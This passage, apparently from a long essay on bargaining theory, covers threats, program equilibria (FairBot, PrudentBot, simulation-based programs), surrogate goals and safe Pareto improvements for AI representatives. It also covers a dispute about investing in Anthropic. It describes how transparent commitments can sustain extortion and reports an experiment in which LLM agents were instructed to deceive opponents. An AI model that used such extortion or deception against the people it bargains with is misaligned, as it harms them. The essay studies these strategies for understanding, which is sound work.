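| 100 | 49.50 | 5.00 |

The ROSE value limits a threatener's gain to an amount in proportion to her demand. A more horrible threat gets her no more than an adequate one, which removes the incentive to build ever worse weapons. The incentive to threaten remains, which is a serious limitation because nearly all the threats in the earlier sections are conditional. For the milder threat in the table, the ROSE value gives Ann slightly more than Nash's solution does. Diffractor acknowledged that the incentive to threaten remains and later reported another candidate that provably avoids this problem, though much about it still needs to be checked.

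The formula also assumes that the second player responds to a move that has already happened and doesn't adopt a policy to influence it. Diffractor chose this assumption deliberately, because once the second player can choose policies, the first can choose policies about those policies, and each level brings back extortion. This keeps the definition clean, but a real opponent need not stop at that level. Diffractor left open whether anything like the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about agents. One commenter thought the value had little to do with decision theory and was better understood as a norm that agents might adopt to avoid bad incentives. On that reading, Ben can use it to decide what to call fair, but it gives Ann no reason to agree with him.

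Its results can be strange even without threats. In one reader's example, a baker has made some bread and can give it to a customer or throw it away. The value sets her payment at one cent, since he has no better use for the bread and can't recover the dollar he spent on ingredients. If they had talked before he baked, she would have agreed to pay $1.01. If she had only an even chance of wanting bread, she could have agreed to pay $2.02 if she did want it. An updateless customer would pay these prices after he baked, even with no agreement, provided the baker bakes only for people he expects to pay, just as Parfit's hitchhiker pays his driver. So the fair price depends on the point in time from which they judge it.

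Games with more than two players needed a different construction. Diffractor first tried combining the two-player values the way the Shapley value does. In one test case, the residents of a house share it with a bomb, which is treated as a player. The bomb gets −1 if it doesn't explode and 0 if it does. The combined value gave the bomb slightly more than −1, even though it could guarantee itself 0 by exploding, and no player has reason to accept less than it can get alone. Averaging over every order of initiative fixed this problem.

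When the players can't pay each other, Diffractor could not prove that a ROSE solution always exists, and some bargaining games have several. Ann and Ben might then agree on the method but want different solutions. Diffractor suggested that they use the same method to bargain over which solution to choose, and expected each round to leave less in dispute. A commenter replied that one stubborn player could still threaten to wreck everything over the small amount remaining.

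## Commitments that depend on reading the other agent's program

In Chicken, a driver who yields 97 per cent of the time deters the other driver only if he knows those odds. The rules of a program game provide this knowledge, because each player submits a program that receives the other program's text as input and then chooses its player's action. Each player's commitment is therefore open to inspection and can depend on the other player's commitment.

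### Cooperating with an exact copy

The economist Preston McAfee described the simplest example in 1984. His program for the prisoner's dilemma fits on one line:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose Ann submits McAfee's program. If Ben submits it too, the programs match and each player gets 2. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Ben therefore does best by submitting the same program, and the same is true of Ann if Ben submits it. In the ordinary one-shot game, Ben would gain by defecting whatever Ann did. Here he can't take advantage of her cooperation, because switching to another program would make hers defect.

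In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs like this, where neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so readable programs allow cooperation but don't guarantee it.

McAfee's program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if Ben adds even a comment to his copy, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Ann could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

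### What readable commitments can achieve

Tennenholtz also proved a general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call a folk theorem. Game theorists use this name for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The only restriction is that each player must get at least a guaranteed minimum, which for player *i* is

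$$m_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Here the other player picks the strategy σ<sub>−i</sub> that hurts player *i* most, and player *i* plays the best response to it. The resulting guaranteed minimum is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier game of Chicken it is −1, because the other driver can do no worse than stand firm, and the best response to that is to yield. No equilibrium gives a player less than her minimum, since she could do better by switching to the best response. Any outcome that gives each player more than her minimum can be an equilibrium if both programs carry out the agreed plan with each other and hold anyone who submits a different program to the minimum.

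In Tennenholtz's version, each program randomises separately, which rules out some good outcomes. In Chicken, the best equal expected payoff is then about 0.04 per driver, reached when each stands firm with probability 1/52. If the drivers tossed one shared coin to decide who yields, each would have an expected payoff of 2.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removed this limitation for two-player games. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines which outcome in the plan is played. For example, the plan might have Ann yield if the fractional part is below 0.5 and Ben yield otherwise. If Ann submits 0.9 and Ben submits 0.4, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so Ann yields. As long as Ben picks his number at random, Ann can't influence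 the result through hers. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions. In Chicken, the fallback is to stand firm, so a driver who names a different plan gets at most −1.

With these devices, every outcome that gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum is an equilibrium, including outcomes that require a shared coin flip. Kalai and colleagues call the commitments voluntary because a player can always submit a plain action instead. But a driver who declines to commit still faces another driver whose fallback is to stand firm, so her freedom to stay out of the agreement is limited.

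The devices can be people instead of software. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

These theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information under certain conditions, and proves a similar theorem for players who start out with such information.

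### Programs that never answer

Ann might want her program to respond to what Ben's program does, however he has written it. This can cause problems if his program also responds to what hers does. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price 50 dollars below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their promises don't determine which. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces.

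Ann's program could run Ben's program to find out how it responds to hers, and then make the same move. This works if Ben's program always defects. But if Ben's program simulates Ann's in the same way, the two programs run each other forever and neither returns a move, as could happen with the crime boss and the mayor.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem by itself. If both programs defect when time runs out, they defect against each other. If they cooperate when time runs out, Ben can submit a program that stalls until Ann's times out and then defects.

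### Cooperation by proof

One solution is to reason about the other program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too, no program can exploit it unless arithmetic is unsound.

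When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. In fact they always cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955:

1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of *P*, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. In other words, if *P* is provable, it is true.
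3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so it is itself provable.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
5. So there is a proof of *P*. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The theorem doesn't make everything provable, because a system can't establish step 2 for most unproved statements. It can here because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect.

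Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, which assumes that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

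| Payoff to the row program | Always cooperates | Always defects | McAfee's program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **McAfee's program** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues think it is right to exploit a program that always cooperates, though it may seem unkind, because the program isn't responding to anything. They give the facetious example of someone with a cold. The virus "cooperated" by not mutating to make her so ill that she had to go to hospital, where it might have started an outbreak. She has no reason to repay it by infecting her friends, because its behaviour, like a natural boulder's, doesn't depend on hers.

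Cooperation based on proofs is hard to achieve. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, and searching for a proof can take impractically long even for simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues present their theorems as showing only that this kind of cooperation is possible.

### Simulation that sometimes stops

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. The chance of cooperating without simulating gives the simulation a way to end.

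Suppose ε is 5 per cent and both players submit this program. Each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain of programs is 20 long on average and is certain to end eventually. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first program, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

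Now suppose Ben submits a program that cooperates with Ann's with probability *c*. His expected payoff is 1.1 + 0.9*c*, which is 1.1 if he always defects and 2 if he always cooperates, so he does best to always cooperate. His program can't cooperate more often in simulations than in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

This method works with programs that nobody can prove anything about, as long as Ann's program can run them. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that uses it also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, so the two players needn't agree in advance on a method.

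Commitments based on simulation are harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number can grow without end. If a program simulates only one opponent, chosen at random, it may see that opponent defect but cannot tell whether the defection is unprovoked or punishes another player.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it runs, so every branch ends. Simulation can then support any outcome that gives every player more than the guaranteed minimum.

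Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't sustain some equal splits as equilibria. For example, suppose three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally. One of them can program himself to defect three quarters of the time, using a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations. Each opponent then has a one in four chance of seeing him only cooperate, in which case that opponent has to cooperate too. What each opponent sees is independent of what the other sees and of what he actually does, so he can sometimes defect without both of them punishing him. He averages at least 10.65 pieces, compared with 10 from the equal split, so the equal split isn't an equilibrium for programs of this kind.

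### Readable programs in Chicken

Three short programs for playing Chicken are enough to show what happens when players can make threats. Each program can recognise the others' text and read the result of a public coin toss that assigns one driver to yield.

- Firm stands firm against every program.
- Flexible follows the coin toss with Flexible or Fair, and yields to every other program.
- Fair follows the coin toss with Flexible or Fair, and stands firm against every other program.

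| | Firm | Flexible | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |
| **Flexible** | −1, 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Fair** | −100, −100 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both drivers submit Fair, neither can gain by changing programs, since any program that Fair doesn't recognise gets at most −1. But Firm against Flexible is also an equilibrium. The firm driver gets 5, the most the game offers, and the other would crash if she stood firm too. Two Flexible programs are not an equilibrium, because either driver could switch to Firm and get 5.

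The equilibrium between two Fair programs is also not very secure. Flexible does just as well as Fair against Fair, so a driver loses nothing by switching to Flexible. If she does, the other driver gains by switching to Firm. A driver who submits Fair and meets Firm loses 100, so protecting the fair outcome requires a threat that is as harmful to carry out as the threats it is meant to deter.

### The same theorem supports extortion

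A fallback that punishes people for breaking a fair agreement can equally well punish them for refusing an unfair one. Suppose Ann can make Ben lose 50 at a cost of 5 to herself, as in the first example of a threat, and Ben can pay her any amount. Both submit the following program:

*If both programs are identical to this one, Ben pays 49 and Ann does not punish him. Otherwise, Ben pays nothing and Ann punishes him.*

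Ben loses 49. If he submitted any other program, Ann's program would punish him and he would lose at least 50. If Ann submitted any other program, Ben would pay nothing and she would get at most 0. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The same is true for any payment from 0 to 50. There is also an equilibrium in which Ben never pays and Ann never punishes.

The theorem permits all this because the guaranteed minimum is a very low standard. It is what Ben can get when Ann harms him as much as she can, even if she also harms herself. If Ann could make him lose 500, his minimum would fall to −500 and he might pay nearly that much.

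Even wasteful outcomes can be equilibria. Two drivers could follow a plan that makes them crash 1 per cent of the time and otherwise toss a coin. Each driver's expected payoff would be 0.98, which is worse than the 2 from always tossing a coin but better than the −1 from defying the plan. Kalai and colleagues' devices could sustain a plan with a crash rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Transparency therefore makes many agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to manage this if they can talk first. That seems reasonable when both mainly want a sale, but talking may not help much if each insists on a different price. Barasz and colleagues likewise acknowledge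 that, in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, programs like FairBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no guidance on how to resolve it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how players whose programs can read each other may fail to agree on anything. Two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. Each principal has a favourite slot, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that demands the other's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. Each then submits a program that always insists on their own favourite slot, so they never meet. Both programs were the best choice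 given the principals' beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. The paper uses this example to introduce programs that renegotiate after such a failure, a form of safe Pareto improvement.

Language models can now write programs for these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict which would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every identifier was scrambled. Then agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games against each other and revised them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without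 exploiting anyone, and some to use deception. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of evolution based on the results, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over a population in the prisoner's dilemma, while plain payoff-maximisers won in a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when the agents could rely on what they had seen. Because the games were repeated, programs could also cooperate through simple reciprocity, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-shot threats.

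### How programs relate to updateless policies

A program assigns an action to every text it might read, so it is a policy whose observation is the other player's program. When Fair reads Firm, it stands firm and crashes, just as an updateless defender retaliates after its threat has failed.

The player who submits the program need not be updateless. A CDT agent would also submit McAfee's program if it expected the other player to do so, because the text it submits causes the other program to cooperate. The rules of the game make the CDT agent's commitment binding and let the other program read it, and an updateless agent needs only the second of these.

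In a program equilibrium, each player considers changing her own program while the other's stays the same. Two updateless agents that reason alike would instead expect their choices to change together, so in Chicken they would not both submit Firm. Choices can be linked in this way even when the agents' code differs. For example, two differently written versions of FairBot reach the same answer through proofs about each other.

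No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. A player therefore has to choose her program based on her prior about which programs she will meet.

Ann's choice between Flexible and Fair is much like the blackmail target's choice between being flexible and being firm. Fair does no better than Flexible against any program in the table, and far worse against Firm. It can be the better choice only if Ben chooses his program by anticipating hers or by reasoning as she does. Letting the programs read each other does not link the players' choices in either of these ways, because the players choose their programs before the programs read each other.

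## Reducing the harm when threats are carried out

Two agents that can't settle who should yield may still agree to make their conflict less destructive. In single combat, for example, two armies each send one champion to fight in place of everyone else. Each side can keep its original demands, but both lose less when those demands are incompatible.

### Surrogate goals

In the first example of a threat, Ann demands 10 from Ben. If he refuses, she can make him lose 50, but she loses 5 herself. Suppose Ben leaves the bargaining to an AI that cares about his interests and also about something that doesn't matter to him, such as a pile of bricks. The AI minds someone knocking down the bricks as much as it minds Ben losing 50. Ann can now threaten to knock down the bricks instead of harming Ben. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Ben loses nothing he cares about.

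Tobias Baumann introduced this idea under the name "surrogate goals". According to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, the AI must be as likely to give in to a threat against the bricks as to an equally credible threat against Ben. Ann chooses which threat to make, and she will threaten the bricks only if she does at least as well that way. Knocking down the bricks should also be slightly easier for her than hurting Ben, to compensate her for the risk that the AI doesn't really care about the bricks.

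Suppose the AI gives in to threats against Ben 40 per cent of the time, and knocking down the bricks would cost Ann 4.9.

| Ann threatens | Chance that the AI gives in | Ann's expected gain | Ben's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40% | 1.00 | 34 |
| The bricks | 40% | 1.06 | 4 |
| The bricks | 30% | −0.43 | 3 |
| The bricks | 60% | 4.04 | 6 |

If the AI is equally likely to give in to either kind of threat, Ann prefers to threaten the bricks, and Ben's expected loss falls from 34 to 4. If the AI gave in to brick threats only 30 per cent of the time, Ann would go back to threatening Ben. If it gave in to them 60 per cent of the time, Ben would pay more often, and people who had never threatened him might start. The AI also has to respond to threats against Ben as it did before, because some threateners won't know about the bricks.

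Ben would not need the altered AI if he could commit to the same policy himself. An updateful Ben would refuse to pay when Ann threatens bricks he doesn't care about, so she would not bother to threaten them. If Ben is updateless, he could pay, because under his prior this policy keeps her from threatening anything that matters to him. He would still have to convince her that this was his policy.

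### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, generalised the idea. In their setting, each player delegates a game to a representative. The players trust their representatives but can't predict what they will do. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives would reach in game *G*. A changed game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on *G* if it is certain that

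$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ge u_i(\Pi(G)) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

No player can end up worse off, and nobody needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, which matters because bargainers often disagree about the likely outcome. For example, if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss.

To compare two games without predicting the outcome of either, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions:

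1. Representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
2. Once the dominated actions are gone, representatives play games with the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by relabelling actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

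In the main example, two countries want the same desert. Each chooses whether to demand it and whether to send an army or only its leader. Sending an army is always better, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both send armies and demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

Now suppose both governments tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as war. The governments could arrange this by paying the representatives accordingly. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so by the second assumption they make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3.

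*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to someone who decides which game other people will play.

### Token games

It is hard to verify that a representative is pursuing an altered goal, especially if the representative is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes commitments that outsiders can check afterwards. In a token game, each player secretly writes down an action, and then both reveal what they wrote. The written actions have no effect by themselves, but the players have already committed to what they will do in the real game for each possible pair of written actions.

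Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so she never concedes, although conceding produces the highest total payoff. The token game makes use of that total. Player 1's word and payoff come first:

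| Words revealed | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 4 |

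Each new payoff is 2.5 plus half the original payoff. This is never less than the original, because no original payoff is above 5. It also preserves the structure of the game, so in both versions daring is better than swerving only if the other player dares less than one time in six.

The players could reduce the harm from a crash further, for example by having player 2 concede and splitting the 8 equally. But daring would then be better than swerving no matter what the other player wrote, so both would dare and get 4 each. A player who had expected to win 5 in the original game would refuse this. The new game has to keep some of the harm from a crash if players are to accept it whatever they expect from the original game.

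### Burning money, transfers and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper also examines what players can gain by committing to destroy some of their own payoff. This can help because the same formula has to apply to all of a player's payoffs. In one example, the formula raises player 1's payoff from 4 to 5 but has to leave player 2's at 0. The players can reach an outcome worth 5 to each, so player 2 commits to destroying her 5. With two players, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that exists only because they can destroy payoff benefits just one of them.

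Transfers help more often, and can create an SPI even when the game has no dominated actions. They don't help in the Chicken game of the earlier sections, where the payoffs are 5 for winning and −1 for yielding to a firm driver. The drivers' payoffs add up to at most 4, which happens whenever exactly one driver yields. In these two outcomes, one driver can gain only if the other loses, so an SPI has to leave both outcomes as they are. Each driver's formula must then keep both 5 and −1 the same, and the only straight-line formula that does this leaves every payoff unchanged.

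In such cases, the players may still gain by involving an outsider. Suppose player 2 in the token-game example can't concede. Every outcome except a crash then has a total payoff of 6, and transfers again can't help. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will swerve and each pay 12 to the holder of a security. That leaves each of them with −9, as in a crash. The security pays nothing in the other cases. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six, so the holder receives 24 one time in 36 and the security is worth two thirds. If a buyer pays that price and the players split it, their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6.

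The sale must not affect how the players play, so they make no other commitments before selling, and a third party can hide the price until they have played. The buyer is only making a bet and has no influence over them. If the buyer assigns some probability to every outcome the players might reach, and pays something for any security with a positive expected value, this method nearly always works. It fails only when all those outcomes have the same total payoff and no discarded outcome has a higher one.

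To see how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and removed strictly dominated actions. They then looked for the SPI with the largest gain in total payoff, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
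|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agree on a single outcome, with transfers | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Give representatives altered goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered goals, with transfers | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with transfers | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

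Token games with transfers do best by a wide margin, but in 71 per cent of the games where they produce an SPI, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to oppose the SPI or to put effort into it. When the test also removes actions dominated by a random mix of other actions, the share of games with an SPI under this method rises from 46 to 52 per cent. These figures help compare methods, but they don't show how often SPIs exist in real disputes, whose payoffs are not random.

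### When players have beliefs about each other

A player with definite beliefs about the other side might expect to do better by turning an SPI down. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem for players who maximise expected utility in program games, where each program can read the other. Their solution is a renegotiation program, which contains an ordinary program as its default and works like this:

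1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, act as the default would have acted in step 2.

Suppose a player is certain that nobody will punish her for renegotiating, meaning that if the two programs don't agree on an improvement, the other program will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default. She then loses nothing by turning her program into a renegotiation program, because either both players get an improvement or nothing changes. If she also prefers to renegotiate when her expected payoff is the same either way, she will always renegotiate.

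The programs still have to propose the same improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list all the improvements it would accept, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, each player then gets at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. They call this guarantee the Pareto meet minimum. In the earlier examples, the principals of the two assistants who fail to schedule a meeting would each get at least 1 instead of 0, and two firm drivers in Chicken would each get at least −1 instead of −100.

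The guarantee depends on what each player can safely offer. Ann can add outcomes that leave Ben no better off than if he had given in to her completely, because such offers don't reward him for being stubborn. If she offered him more, he might remove her favourite outcomes from his own list. Her list must also depend on his program. Otherwise, she might offer a fallback to a program that would have agreed to something better for her. She must be certain that Ben won't respond to her additions in a way that hurts her. Even then, the players may get no more than the minimum.

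### Holding players to the agreement

In the desert example, each government's instructions have to depend on the other's. If only one country left its army at home, the other could invade, gaining 5 while the unarmed country lost 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that can read each other can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each player at least their guaranteed minimum. Each program plays the new game only if the other does too.

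Some SPIs need a commitment from only one side. In one example, two people each own a robot, and the second robot tightly guards a shared resource because the first would otherwise steal it. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts its goals so that the robots' remaining choice between two projects keeps the same structure. The second robot then relaxes its guard, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 in every outcome.

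A token game needs something to enforce its result. If both players write "dare" in the example, they must accept a 5/12 chance of an actual crash. Two updateful players would rather back out, and if each expects this, writing "dare" is no longer dangerous, which changes the game. Courts or concern for reputation could hold them to the agreement. Updateless players might not need either, but each would have to know that the other was updateless.

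### Would representatives play the two games alike?

Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, even if its label has nothing to do with the payoffs. Two games with identical payoffs may therefore turn out differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects how people play, it should be part of the description of the game. This protects the second assumption but narrows it to fewer games. They also note that in the traditional story of Chicken, drivers win admiration for taking a real risk, so settling the matter more safely may be worth less to them.

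The first assumption can fail if the representatives play repeatedly, can make further commitments, or are updateless. For example, an updateless agent cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperating is strictly dominated. So if two representatives reason alike, removing dominated actions may change how they play, and an argument for an SPI that relies on removing them no longer works.

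Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument. It shows that the desert agreement is better for both countries than letting their representatives play the original game freely, but it doesn't rule out a government's other options, such as ordering its representative to demand the desert whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this gap by allowing any program as the default, but they have to make assumptions about what players believe.

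### Cheaper conflict and bolder demands

If players know that conflict will do less harm, they may demand more. In the commitment race described earlier, a driver should commit without looking only if the chance *c* that the other has already committed is below about 3 per cent. Suppose both drivers know that if they both commit, a fallback will give them −1 each instead of −100. Committing is then worth 5 − 6*c* and waiting is worth 2 − 3*c*, so committing is better unless the other driver is certain to have committed. Both therefore commit and get −1 each, although they could have averaged 2 if both had waited.

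A player should therefore accept an SPI only if it doesn't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of this condition. An agent satisfies "participation independence" if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side refused the SPI. It satisfies "foreknowledge independence" if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent meets the first condition but not the second if, for example, it demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't. The center hasn't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

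The order of decisions may matter too. If Ben sets his AI's bargaining policy after learning that Ann will threaten only the bricks, he has reason to tell it never to give in, and Ann will go back to threatening him. He should give the AI its surrogate goal first and then let it choose the policy, since the AI, unlike Ben, would care about losing the bricks.

The agenda also finds a weakness in the method that guarantees the Pareto meet minimum. As published, the method offers the fallback even to programs that bargain harder because of it. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the center has yet to confirm that the mathematics works. An opponent might also respond only to whether an agent uses SPIs, and be more aggressive if it does. Being able to read each other's programs doesn't remove the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto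 improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

### Competing improvements

A game may have several SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Suppose the two countries had a second way to avoid war, in which the first country peacefully got the desert whenever their demands clashed. The first country would prefer this one and the other would prefer the original, so they would again have to bargain.

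Players disagree about which SPI to use more often with some methods than with others, and the disagreements can also be more severe. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, when token games with transfers were used, both players could gain but had different favourite SPIs in 8.4 per cent of cases. If one player got their favourite, the other got on average only 9 per cent of their maximum possible gain. With altered goals and no transfers, such disagreements arose in only 0.2 per cent of games, and the other player still got 46 per cent. Transfers make more improvements possible, but they also let each player claim more of the gain.

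Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever safe Pareto improvement the other side wants, as long as it can't be safely improved further. She may get little of the gain. But if their two assumptions hold, she can't end up worse off than in the original game, whereas a driver who always yields in Chicken has no such guarantee.

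## Do AI developers' choices correlate with those of investors or future AI systems?

When the players are programs that can read each other's code, it is clear how one player's policy affects the other's, but people deciding whether to fund or build AI have to guess how their policies affect other people's. An updateless agent acts differently from a CDT agent only if its policy affects something that its act does not cause. This can happen because someone else decides by the same reasoning, as a copy does in the prisoner's dilemma, or because someone predicts the policy and responds to it, as the driver does with Parfit's hitchhiker.

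A correlation between two people's choices doesn't show that either condition holds. Suppose two investors read the same favorable report and both lean towards investing. If one then declines, that doesn't change what the other has read, so the other still invests. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that FDT gives the same advice as CDT when there is no logical connection between the two choices.

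### The exchange about Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, who also funds work on AI safety, was one of the first investors in Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers. In September 2025 he replied to a forum post that criticised the safety community for supporting the company. He wrote that people often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. He thought these critics were usually wrong to imply that AI would progress much more slowly without his money. But he granted that the criticism was fair from an FDT perspective, and noted that Wei Dai, who originated UDT, had turned down the same opportunity to invest.

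Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He was open to a better policy, but said it would have to account for how easily prominent AI founders raise money. He thought that in most alternative histories, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. He gives more when he is richer, and believes his donations matter more if AI progresses quickly.

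Dai replied that FDT had nothing to do with his decision. He finds it very unclear how to apply such theories in practice, and mostly relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He had declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought would increase the risk of catastrophe, or acquire a financial reason to think well of the company. These reasons concern the effects of his own act on other people and himself, so a CDT agent could decline for the same reasons.

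Tallinn apologised for misdescribing Dai's view. He said he uses "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to everyone in his reference class, the set of people whose choices he treats as correlated with his own. He thought it plausible that he and Dai were in the same reference class. Dai suspected that for a typical human decision this class is tiny, containing little more than copies of the same person in other possible universes.

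### One investor among ten

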